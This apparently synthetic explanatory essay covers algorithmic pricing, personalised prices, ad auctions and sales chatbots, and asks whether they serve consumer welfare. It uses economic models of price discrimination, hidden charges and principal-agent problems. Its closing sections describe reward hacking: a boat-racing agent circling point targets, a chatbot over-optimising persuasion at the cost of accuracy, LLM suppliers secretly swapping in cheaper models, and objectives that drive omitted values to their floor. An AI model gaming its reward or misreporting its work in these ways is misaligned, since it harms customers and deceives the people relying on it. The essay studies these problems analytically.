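# Whether firms' automated optimisation of profit diverges from consumer welfare

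## Profit, consumer welfare and the systems that set prices and sell

Many firms now use software to make decisions that managers or salespeople used to make, such as what price to charge, whom to show an advertisement, and what to tell a customer who asks about a product. The firm sets the software a goal, usually profit or something that tends to rise with it, such as sales or clicks. Economists have long asked how far a firm's pursuit of profit serves its customers. Automation reopens the question because software can change a price every few minutes, use data about each shopper, and optimise for a badly chosen goal as thoroughly as for a good one.

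Automated profit optimisation can help or harm customers. When a hotel's software fills an otherwise empty room by cutting its price, both the guest and the hotel are better off. If the same software detects that a traveller has no time to look elsewhere and charges more for the same room, the hotel gains what the traveller loses.

### Measuring what buyers and sellers gain

A system's objective is the quantity that a firm tells or trains it to maximise. A proxy is a measurable substitute for the real goal. For example, a hotel chain may care about its profit over ten years, but nobody can observe that tonight, so its software maximises tonight's revenue instead. Profit is revenue minus cost. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and the markup is the price minus marginal cost.

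Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they actually paid, summed over all buyers. A guest who would have paid up to £90 for a room and pays £60 has a surplus of £30. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus profit. Deadweight loss is the total surplus lost when a sale does not happen even though the buyer values the product at more than it costs to make.

Suppose a single seller faces the demand curve q = 100 − p, where p is the price and q the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to make. This is roughly a market of 100 buyers who each want one unit, the keenest willing to pay about 100, the next about 99, and so on down. The seller's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Raising the price by one earns one more on each of the 100 − p units still sold, but loses the markup, p − 20, on the buyer who drops out. Profit is highest at a price of 60, where the gain and the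 loss are equal. The seller then sells 40 units at a markup of 40 and earns 1,600. The keenest buyer gains about 40 and the last gains nothing, an average of 20 across 40 buyers, so consumer surplus is 800.

At a price of 20, the seller would sell 80 units and make no profit, and consumer surplus would be 3,200. Raising the price from 20 to 60 therefore costs buyers 2,400. The seller collects 1,600 of that. Nobody receives the other 800, which is the deadweight loss: the value, above the cost of production, that another 40 buyers would have got from the product at the lower price.

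The result also depends on the software's objective and on what the seller knows. If the firm tells its software to maximise revenue, perhaps because sales are easier to track than costs, the software will charge 50. This mismatch with the firm's goal of maximising profit lowers profit to 1,500 and raises consumer surplus to 1,250. If instead the seller knows the most that each buyer would pay and charges exactly that, it sells 80 units, reaching every buyer willing to pay at least what a unit costs to supply, and consumer surplus is zero. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. *This time it's personal*, a Bank of England article by Lombardelli and Patel (2026), describes firms that tailor offers to customer data as trying to move towards it.

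| What the seller does | Price | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at marginal cost | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Maximises revenue | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 2,750 |
| Maximises profit with one price | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Charges each buyer the most they would pay | 20 to 100 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |

The last row matches the first on total surplus but has the lowest consumer surplus. The first row is only a benchmark, since a firm that has to pay for rent and research could not survive on a markup of zero.

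### What surplus leaves out

Consumer surplus counts a pound the same whoever holds it, so a change that takes ten pounds from a poor household and gives eleven to a rich one counts as an improvement. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the office-supply chain Staples varied its online prices with a shopper's inferred location, and that customers far from a competing store often saw the higher price. Average income was about $59,900 in areas where the discount appeared and $48,700 in the rest. Hedges (2026) recounts the case in *Your Data, Their Profit*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by a former chief data officer of Visa. Pricing based only on nearby competition can still result in higher prices for poorer people, and total consumer surplus does not measure that effect.

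Consumer surplus is also calculated from what shoppers are willing to pay, even when they have been misled. A false "only 2 left" notice may push a shopper's limit from 40 to 60, and a purchase at 50 would then count as a surplus of 10, though the product is no better than before. This matters more for advertising and sales talk than for prices, because persuasion can shift the demand curve that economists use to measure the gain, while a price picks a point on that curve.

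The sum also leaves out privacy and fairness. Hedges objects to firms collecting personal data without informed consent, and this objection would stand even if some shoppers paid less as a result. People can also resent a pricing practice regardless of its effect on their bills. Lombardelli and Patel report a Bank of England survey in which 44% of households expected to pay more because some firms set prices dynamically, and 8% expected to pay less.

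### What firms tell each kind of system to maximise

Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, define the practice as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices", with managers supplying some mix of rules, constraints and objectives. The simplest programs have only rules. A repricer on an online marketplace, for example, might undercut the cheapest rival by one cent but never go below cost. In the experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants built such programs from a short menu of rules: keep the last price, set a fixed price, raise or lower their own price, or base it on the rival's last price. Such a program has no objective to maximise. It follows a rule that a person wrote as a guess about how to reach their own objective.

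The objective of demand-estimation software is profit. It uses past sales to predict how many units will sell at each possible price, then picks the price with the highest predicted profit after costs. Spann and colleagues describe a company that runs gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums in the United States and Canada. It used to change prices twice a year, because staff had to print and replace the tags. Electronic shelf labels let it change prices at any time, but its managers restricted the optimiser with minimum and maximum prices, limits on how often prices could change, and limits on the price gap between similar products. The optimiser could not price a plush raccoon at $10 and a penguin at $90, even if those prices had the highest predicted profit. Managers add such constraints because they care about things the objective omits, such as whether customers find a price reasonable.

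A third group of systems learns by trial and error. Hedges explains the two common forms. An A/B test splits visitors evenly between price A and price B for a fixed period. A multi-armed bandit keeps shifting visitors towards whichever price is earning more, and a contextual bandit does so separately for different kinds of visitor. The objective is the reward that the firm assigns to each outcome, usually revenue or profit. Walmart holds a patent, granted in 2022, on using a bandit to estimate demand for the items in a shopper's electronic basket, though the patent doesn't show that Walmart uses the method in its shops. More complex systems also take rivals' last prices as input, so they can learn how rivals respond.

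Pricing agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, receive their objective in words. An instruction to raise margins without upsetting the biggest accounts leaves the model to determine what counts as upsetting them. *B2B pricing*, an article by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells pricing services, describes agents that would monitor costs, competitors and customer data and update price lists unaided. In its main example, however, a language-model assistant at a distributor with $15 billion in sales only recommended price changes, worth about half a percentage point of margin, and staff spent a month reviewing them before any took effect. Such partial delegation is common. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points to hotel-pricing programs that only advise a human manager.

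When someone opens an app, an automated auction chooses which ads they see. The platform typically weighs each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that this person will click or buy. The result affects the profits of both the advertiser and the platform. According to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, credited improved models with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions (completed actions such as purchases) on Facebook. Meta also reports a proxy for what viewers gain, which it defines itself. Its company post *2026* (2026) gives a 12% rise in "ads quality", meaning how relevant, useful and enjoyable the ads are.

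Sales chatbots both persuade customers and complete the sale. Movida, a Brazilian car-rental company, put a Meta agent on WhatsApp to handle bookings from the choice of vehicle to payment. PPC Land relays Movida's report that, over one month, daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier and the agent completed 85% of conversations without a human. Faster booking is convenient for customers, but the number of bookings does not show whether they got the car they needed or would otherwise have booked by telephone.

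### Dynamic prices, personalised prices and price tests

Any of these pricing systems can vary a price in three ways. Dynamic pricing changes the price over time as demand, stock or rivals' prices change, but everyone sees the same price at any given moment. Personalised pricing charges people different prices based on data about them; lawmakers and campaigners often call it surveillance pricing. In a price test, the firm shows different prices to randomly chosen customers to learn how demand responds.

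Public debate often confuses prices that change over time, prices tailored to individual shoppers, and prices varied at random as a test. In February 2024 the burger chain Wendy's announced digital menu boards that could change prices through the day, and within days of a public outcry it promised not to raise prices at busy times. At any given moment, everyone in the queue would have seen the same prices. In December 2025 an investigation by Consumer Reports and two campaign groups found that the grocery-delivery service Instacart was showing different shoppers different prices for the same items at the same time. Hedges lists the case as surveillance pricing, while the Associated Press described the programme, which Instacart ended that month, as a test of how much shoppers would pay. Deciding between these descriptions requires finding out whether the price differences depended on anything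 about the shoppers or were assigned at random.

The distinction matters for welfare because it affects what buyers can do about a high price. Airlines use dynamic pricing to move demand from one time to another (Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, 2026, *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*), so a flexible traveller can avoid a peak fare by flying on a different day. Waiting does little for a shopper whose high price comes from a personal profile. A price test charges some shoppers more by chance, and its lasting effect depends on whether the firm uses the results to set one better-informed price for everybody or a separate price for each group. Contextual bandits make the distinction less clear because they test prices and tailor them to shoppers at the same time.

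### How widely firms use them

Estimates of how common algorithmic pricing is vary widely with who is surveyed and what they are asked. The most useful recent figures on consumer prices come from the Bank of England's survey of more than 1,600 UK firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Lombardelli and Patel report that 21% of firms in consumer-facing sectors used algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and 31% expected to within a year. Personalised pricing was more common in most sectors, but the survey counts loyalty schemes as personalised pricing, and most of what firms reported was simple pricing of that kind. Hotels have moved furthest towards dynamic pricing. About 80% of UK room rates now change at least once a month, compared with 15% in 2005.

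Spann and colleagues found a much higher share, with 67.6% of the pricing managers they surveyed working at firms that used pricing algorithms for at least some products. But they had only 71 usable responses, collected through a professional network for pricing specialists and their own LinkedIn accounts, and most respondents worked at large, long-established companies. About half of the firms with algorithms still changed prices once a quarter or less.

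Overall AI adoption figures don't show how many firms use AI to set prices or sell. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text. The US Census Bureau's survey put the American figure at 18% in December 2025. Figures for particular uses are generally lower. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that 5.4% of enterprises used AI for marketing or sales in 2025. In November 2025, McKinsey surveyed 419 executives at firms that sell to other businesses and found that about 20% used generative AI for list prices, promotions or quotes, and almost none used autonomous agents for these tasks. The trend is upward from a low base. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin by Adams, Liu and Miller (2026),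 reports that the share of US pricing job advertisements asking for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024.

Surveys of firms probably understate how far advertising is automated, because a few platforms run the optimiser for millions of clients, and a shopkeeper who buys advertisements this way may not think of it as adopting AI. PPC Land reports that Meta's Advantage+ suite, which automates the choice of audience, placement and budget, passed $75 billion in annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's advertising revenue for that quarter was $59.36 billion, so Advantage+ accounts for a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue. More than a million businesses a week were using Meta's agents to talk to customers or complete sales.

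### Two gaps

The effect on consumers depends on two separate gaps. The first is between the interests of consumers and those of the firm. In the worked example, software that does exactly what the seller wants charges 60, and buyers would be better off at any lower price. The second is between the firm's goal and the objective set in its software. If the seller in the example wants profit but has the software maximise revenue, the price is 50.

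Economists analyse both gaps as principal-agent problems, in which a principal relies on an agent with different interests or information. Narrowing one gap does not necessarily narrow the other. Correcting the revenue-maximising software to maximise profit gains the seller 100 but costs buyers 450. In other cases, the correction helps both sides. A chatbot rewarded for completed sales may persuade customers to buy things they later return, and fixing the reward spares customers that trouble and saves the firm the refunds.

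## Economic theory: when maximising profit serves consumers and when it does not

The main argument that a firm's pursuit of profit serves its customers is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in 1951. If every firm maximises profit, every buyer does as well as they can with the money they have, and nobody is large enough to influence prices, then the outcome is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

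Buyers keep buying until one more unit is worth no more to them than its price, and firms keep producing until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. Since both sides face the same price, the last unit sold is worth about what it cost to make, so no further trade could benefit both a buyer and a seller. In the worked example, where each unit costs 20 to make, competing sellers would undercut each other until the price reached 20, and buyers would get the full surplus of 3,200.

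Buyers benefit when sellers have to compete for them. Efficiency alone does not guarantee buyers much gain, since perfect price discrimination is efficient but leaves them no surplus.

The theorem also depends on four conditions that automation affects: there are many sellers, buyers know what they are buying, their preferences do not depend on how firms sell to them, and production and trade do not harm outsiders.

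### Automation and the theorem's conditions

It is unclear whether AI will leave buyers with more sellers to choose from or fewer. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models firms that must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms adopt it first because they can spread the cost over more sales. As AI gets cheaper, these firms expand and sales become more concentrated, until about 15% of firms use AI. After that, smaller firms win back market share as they adopt it too. US adoption has already passed 15%, so the model implies that concentration should now fall as AI spreads.

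Markups may behave differently. In the model, if adoption grows because AI gets better or cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, since adopters' costs fall and they keep part of the saving. Buyers could still pay less, because a markup can rise while the price falls. American data loosely fit this picture. Between 2010 and 2018, an industry whose AI hiring grew one standard deviation faster than average saw its top firm's share of sales rise by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025 that relationship almost disappeared, while the link with markups persisted. These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and they cover all kinds of AI, most of which is unrelated to pricing.

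How well competition protects buyers depends on how quickly rivals match price cuts, as well as on the number of firms. Having many sellers protects buyers because each seller can gain customers by undercutting the rest. If rivals' software matches a price cut within minutes, the cut wins few customers and sellers have less reason to make it. Economists have used simulated markets to test whether this leads learning algorithms to collude.

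Automation can leave buyers better or worse informed. A search tool can compare fifty hotels in a second, which no traveller could do by telephone. But a platform with data on how a million people have used a product may predict a new customer's reaction to it better than the customer can.

The theorem assumes fixed preferences, but persuasion can change them. Software that tests thousands of messages keeps those that sell, whether they inform or mislead people. Better prediction therefore makes the assumption less likely to hold where pressure sells more than information does.

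A firm's profit objective leaves out harm to outsiders, such as pollution, however well its software predicts demand. Faster price changes can help when the price follows a cost that everyone shares. *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, cites trials in which households cut their electricity use at peak prices. But data collection also affects outsiders, because information about one shopper helps a firm predict what similar shoppers will pay, including shoppers who never agreed to share anything.

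### Using data to split a market

Suppose a single seller has data that sort its buyers into groups but do not show exactly what each buyer would pay. The seller charges each group the most profitable price. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out every combination of profit and consumer surplus that such groupings could produce.

Consumer surplus cannot fall below zero, because buyers can walk away. Profit cannot fall below what the seller would earn by charging everybody one price, because the seller could always ignore the data. Profit and consumer surplus together cannot exceed the total gain available from trade. Surprisingly, any combination within these limits can be produced by some way of grouping buyers.

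In a small example, six people each want one unit of a product that costs nothing to make. Two value it at 1, two at 2 and two at 3. If the seller charges everyone the same price, it earns 6 at a price of 1, 8 at a price of 2 and 6 at a price of 3, so it charges 2. The two people who value the product at 3 gain 1 each, and the two who value it at 1 don't buy it. Averaged over all six people, profit is 4/3 and consumer surplus is 1/3.

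Now suppose the data put people with values of 1, 1, 2 and 3 in one group and people with values of 2 and 3 in another. In the group of four, the seller earns 4 by charging either 1 or 2, and only 3 by charging 3. In the pair, its best price is 2, which also earns 4. If it charges 1 to the group of four and 2 to the pair, everyone buys. Profit is still 8, but consumer surplus has doubled to 4, or 2/3 per person. The seller loses nothing by charging the larger group 1 instead of 2, because half of that group would buy only at the lower price, and the other two members get the lower price too.

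A different split can leave the same six people with no gain from buying. One group contains the buyers with values of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the other contains only the remaining buyer, who values the product at 2. In the group of five, the seller earns 6 by charging either 2 or 3. If it charges them 3 and charges the lone buyer 2, profit is again 8, and everyone who buys pays the most they are willing to pay.

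| What the data allow | Groups and prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | All six at 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The best split for buyers | 1, 1, 2, 3 at a price of 1; 2, 3 at a price of 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A split that leaves buyers nothing | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 at a price of 3; 2 at a price of 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Full knowledge of each buyer | Each at their own value | 12 | 0 | 12 |

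Both splits assume that the seller chooses in a particular way between two equally profitable prices. This assumption matters little, because in a market with thousands of buyers, moving a few of those willing to pay the most out of the low-price group would make the low price strictly more profitable while barely changing consumer surplus.

A more serious difficulty is that a seller who controls the data has no reason to choose the split that is best for buyers. Dividing buyers into finer groups never lowers its profit, which reaches 12 when it knows everyone's value. Bergemann and colleagues instead imagine an internet company that holds the data and gives sellers only the information that helps consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. Even then, people who value the product equally would pay different prices depending on their group, so they would still have a reason to hide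 how much they want it.

*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to the step in the original argument that converts groupings with random prices into groupings where each group faces one fixed price, and proposes a new definition to repair it. The potential gains to buyers are smaller when a firm sells several versions of a product, such as economy and business class. According to *Consumer-Optimal Segmentation* (2024), generally no grouping can then achieve full efficiency, and if demand is elastic enough relative to costs, buyers do best when the seller does not divide them at all.

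Buyers' gains from a profit-maximising seller are also limited, whatever the mix of buyers, because the seller would raise the price if most buyers were willing to pay far more. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir, 2026) showed that if nobody values the product above v and the seller's profit is π per person, consumer surplus is at most π ln(v/π) per person. This limit never exceeds v/e, or about 37% of v.

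Where a real firm falls within these bounds depends on what it can learn from its data, so it has to be measured. Field experiments, such as one at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, do this for individual firms. The kind of data can matter a great deal. The economist Benjamin Shiller estimated that Netflix could have raised its profit by about 13% by basing prices on people's web browsing, but hardly at all by basing them on demographic data.

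### When rivals have the data too

When firms compete, the same data can benefit buyers. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) takes as its benchmark a model that Thisse and Vives analysed in 1988. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street one mile long, with shoppers living evenly along it. The shops sell equally good products that cost nothing to supply, and walking costs a shopper £1 a mile. If each shop must set one price for everybody, both charge £1.

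If the shops know where everyone lives, they compete for each person separately. For a customer a quarter of a mile from the left-hand shop, the right-hand shop will cut its price as low as zero, but it is half a mile further away, so the left-hand shop can charge 50p and still make the sale. Only people at the ends of the street still pay £1. The average price falls to 50p, which halves the shops' profits.

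CCIA bases its defence of personalised pricing on this kind of result. Citing work by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, it argues that when rivals can identify a firm's customers, they can offer them targeted discounts, which the firm has to match or lose the sale.

If more people lived near the middle of the street, some people would lose from personalised pricing. A small price cut would then win many customers, so competition would push the single price below £1. People at the ends, who strongly prefer one shop, would pay more under personalised pricing than at that single price. Rhodes and Zhou extended the analysis to any number of firms and found that consumers as a group still gain, provided that everyone would buy from one of the firms at the single price and that weak preferences are relatively more common than strong ones.

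The result can reverse when high costs or good alternatives keep enough people from buying. One reason is that firms setting personal prices pass on all of a cost increase to people with two acceptable options, whereas firms setting a single price absorb part of it. Another is that as costs rise, more people find only one product worth buying, and its seller can charge each of them the most they would pay. In one of Rhodes and Zhou's numerical examples with two firms, personalised pricing raised profits once about 11% of people would have bought nothing under a single price, and it lowered consumer surplus once that share reached about 18%. Between those two shares, both firms and consumers gained. With a different spread of valuations, the thresholds were 18% and 29%.

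These findings limit what regulators can learn from sales figures. CCIA recommends a test that it credits to the economist Hal Varian: if personalised prices lead a firm to sell more, total surplus has probably risen. But in the partly served markets that Rhodes and Zhou model, personalised pricing raises both sales and total surplus and can still reduce consumer surplus. In the extreme case of perfect price discrimination, the earlier worked example showed sales doubling while buyers were left with no surplus.

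CCIA also argues that Rhodes and Zhou's favourable case applies to groceries, because nearly everyone buys them. Whether it applies depends partly on how the market is defined, since nearly every household buys food but far fewer buy salmon. It also depends on rival shops having equally good data. Rhodes and Zhou found that when only some firms can personalise prices, consumers can be worse off than when all firms can or none can. In the street example, a right-hand shop without data could offer its rival's neighbours a price of zero only by offering its own loyal customers the same price, so the left-hand shop would face weaker competition.

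In the long run, if firms enter freely until none makes a profit, personalised pricing in Rhodes and Zhou's model leads to the efficient number of firms. Consumers gain because, with no profit left, all the surplus goes to them.

The effect on consumers also depends on what the data reveal about a shopper. Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, studied two firms that compete for some customers while each also has captive ones, who never consider the other firm. For any given level of industry profit, consumers do worst when the data separate captive customers perfectly from the rest. Captive customers then pay the monopoly price, while competition removes the markup for everyone else. Firms that know which shop a person prefers can end up undercutting each other to win that person, but a firm has no reason to offer a discount to someone it knows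 never looks elsewhere.

### Hidden charges and hidden defects

In the cases so far, buyers knew what they were getting and what it would cost. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) asked whether competition protects buyers who do not know these things. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests book without thinking about extras, then spend $20 on things like parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes the advertised room rate down to $80, and the hotel breaks even.

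A rival could advertise the room at $100 with free extras and warn travellers about other hotels' charges. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that firms have good reason to do this, because they can win customers by offering a lower total cost. But a guest who hears the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. If they value the inconvenience at $10, the stay effectively costs them $90, which is less than the rival's $100. The rival has then taught its competitor's guests to avoid the charges without winning their business, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

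When a hotel market has both careful and careless guests, the careless ones subsidise the careful ones. If 80% of guests overlook the extras, the room rate settles at $84. Those guests pay $104 in total, while a careful guest's total is $94, counting the inconvenience. Hotels make no extra profit from this, so low profits and fierce competition don't prove that customers are getting a fair deal.

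Hotels can hide the price of extras and sell them at $20 to careless guests alone, or advertise them at $10, which careful guests would also accept. Hotels hide the price if more than half of guests are careless, because that earns more. Below that share, they advertise the price, and every guest pays $100 in total.

In the model, hotels cannot tell careful guests from careless ones. If every hotel had software that could, competition would cut the careless guests' room rate to $80 and their total to $100, and careful guests would lose their subsidy. If only one hotel had the software, it could accept only careless guests at the going rate of $84 and make $4 on each.

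The Nobel laureates George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more broadly in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools* that if a human weakness offers a profit, some firm will exploit it. They call this a "phishing equilibrium", where phishing means getting people to do things that serve the phisherman's interest and not their own. If Cinnabon had not put its sweet-smelling bakeries in airports, they argue, somebody else would have had a similar idea. A critical review from the libertarian Cato Institute quotes their remark that advertisers can use statistical tests to see what works. Pricing and advertising software now runs such tests continuously, so a firm can exploit a weakness that none of its staff has noticed.

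In *Phools and Their Money*, the economist Arnold Kling objects that Akerlof and Shiller give no criteria for predicting which markets work this way, or for distinguishing manipulation from satisfying a taste they dislike. Most people who smell the cinnamon rolls walk past. Kling argues that if sellers exploited every weakness, people would be wise to avoid markets altogether, yet most transactions benefit both sides.

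Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, do offer a criterion, namely how long a product's defects can stay hidden. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good (value 1) or bad (value 0), and the user learns which by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their defects do not show for a while, as with a mobile game that has impressive graphics and easy early wins. Without AI, the platform knows no more than the user about which products are glossy, but with AI it can work this out from the behaviour of similar users, and the user does not realise that it can.

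The platform charges whatever the user currently expects the product to be worth. Suppose the user thinks that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. The price starts at 0.50 and rises while no bad news arrives, because the user grows more confident. If gloss never fades, a glossy product never produces bad news, and its price climbs towards 0.67 although the product is worthless. A product without gloss has a one-third chance of being bad, in which case the user eventually finds out and stops paying. The platform therefore earns more by offering the worthless product.

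The incentive reverses when gloss fades quickly. Users would soon discover a glossy product's defects, so the platform steers them towards better products, and both users and the platform gain compared with the world without AI. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, a summary published by the Brookings Institution, gives an equivalent condition, that AI helps if users quickly discover and correct their mistakes. When gloss lasts, adding a product can make users worse off if there are already enough products and they look similar at the start, because the platform has one more chance to find a glossy one.

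The harm also depends on users trusting what the platform offers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users understood what the platform knew, they might suspect a trick whenever it offered anything other than the product that looked most promising. The platform then could not use its information, even to help them.

### Learning, reputation and comparison tools

People who pay a hidden charge usually notice it in the end, and Gabaix and Laibson calculate how much this helps. Suppose guests make five hotel stays and overlook the extras on the first four. Their condition for hidden prices then requires more than 62.5% of guests to start out careless, up from 50%. If guests learn after a single stay, the condition cannot be met. They cite evidence that bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new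 charges. Learning also helps little with rare purchases. Kling, though sceptical, accepts that most people lack the financial knowledge to choose the best mortgage and can be exploited.

Reputation gives a firm its own reason for restraint. Gabaix and Laibson mention a suggestion by Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff that high add-on prices are partly a mistake by firms, which would earn more over time by charging less and building a good reputation. If so, a hotel whose software maximises tonight's revenue is ignoring the guests who never return, and a longer-term objective would benefit both the hotel and its guests. This works only for harms that customers can recognise and trace to the firm, so a product whose defects stay hidden for years does little damage to its seller's reputation in the meantime.

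Comparison tools help with the prices they display. Gabaix and Laibson point out that a travel site that compares the room rates of nearby hotels may not show what each hotel charges for extras. Such a site can intensify competition over room rates without affecting the hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson also cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

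Even a tool that displayed every charge would not help everyone at first. Suppose it reduced the share of careless hotel guests from 80% to 60%. Hotels would have fewer people to collect the $20 from, so the room rate would rise from $84 to $88, and the remaining careless guests would pay $108 instead of $104. Once the share fell below half, hotels would stop hiding the extras, and everyone would pay $100. Theory shows that both outcomes are possible, but only data can show how many guests in a real market overlook the extras and how much those extras cost them.

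## Principal-agent theory: from consumer to firm to machine

The models in the previous section mostly treat a firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, owners hire managers, managers set objectives for software, and the software deals with customers. Principal-agent theory studies what can go wrong at each step. The principal, who delegates the work, often cannot see how well the agent does it. The agent may therefore work less carefully than they would for themselves, which economists call moral hazard.

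A firm that runs its sales chatbot on another company's language model adds one more step of delegation. Suppliers often charge per token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a supplier paid this way earns more from long-winded answers and can save money by secretly using a cheaper model.

### Paying for what can be measured

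In most principal-agent models before 1991, the agent had a single task, and the question was how strongly to reward performance on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to spend more time on the basic skills the test measures, and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which it does not measure.

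In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides time between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Both tasks are equally tiring, so the worker compares only what an hour of each earns. If there is any bonus, the worker spends every hour on the measured task. Without a bonus, the worker still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. The worker then has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. If the job is worthless unless somebody does the unmeasured task, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

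More often, extra effort on one task displaces only some effort from the other. If the employer measures the first task without error, the best bonus per unit of effort is

α = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of selling earns a firm 30, and an extra hour of helping existing customers earns it 40 in future business. If an hour of selling displaces half an hour of help, the best bonus is 10 an hour, well below the 30 that the selling brings in. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −10. Since salespeople could easily sell less to avoid a penalty, the firm does best to pay no bonus.

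Real sales forces loosely fit this pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. The model predicts this choice, along with lower commissions for the firm's own staff, if part of a salesperson's job is to build customer goodwill, which nobody can measure.

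An employer can also restrict what the agent does without changing the agent's pay. Managers of the gift-shop chain described earlier did something similar when they limited how far their optimiser could move prices.

### From contracts to machine objectives

In principle, an employer could solve the problem with a contract that specified the right reward for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that nobody can write such a contract, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. The paper argues that the designers of AI systems face much the same limits when they write a reward function, the rule that scores what a system does. For example, a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets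 that gave points and never finished the race.

When a contract or reward leaves something out, customers may be harmed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a repair shop that paid mechanics for each completed repair, which led them to mislead customers about what needed repairing. The shop could easily count repairs but could not easily check diagnoses. The firm can also lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that a social network that optimises for clicks may reduce how much people use it in the long run.

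The analogy between employees and software is imperfect because employees have interests of their own, whereas a designer chooses what to reward a machine for. That choice should make a machine easier to align, but the machine's behaviour follows the reward as written, which may differ from what the designer meant. An employee also understands many things that the contract leaves unsaid. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because they expect blame or a bill for breaking it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Large language models have narrowed this difference because they have learned much about ordinary social expectations from text. Researchers have begun to test whether training a model to maximise sales makes it less honest.

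In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that an agent has limited effort, that its work has more dimensions of quality than anyone evaluates, and that evaluation at least partly drives its behaviour. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions nobody evaluates.

Suppose a firm values a chatbot's persuasiveness and accuracy equally but scores only persuasiveness. If the score drives half of the chatbot's behaviour and the firm's real priorities drive the other half, accuracy gets half the weight of persuasiveness. If each rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the chatbot puts 80% of its effort into persuasion, while the firm would want an even split.

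Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, such as the ability to check stock or offer discounts. The number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and evaluation is unlikely to keep up. But their result does not weight interactions by importance, so a firm that checks the few important ones may lose little.

Economists' standard answer to some of these problems is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of their decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a machine equivalent, basing a system's reward on a broad range of the firm's results, such as advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as on its performance of its immediate task. This would bring the software closer to the firm's goal, but customers' interests would count only as far as they affect the firm's results.

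### When an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective does serious harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The person gives a machine a fixed objective that omits at least one attribute, and the machine keeps improving its score until it can go no higher.

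Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. While any omitted attribute is above its floor, the machine can lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

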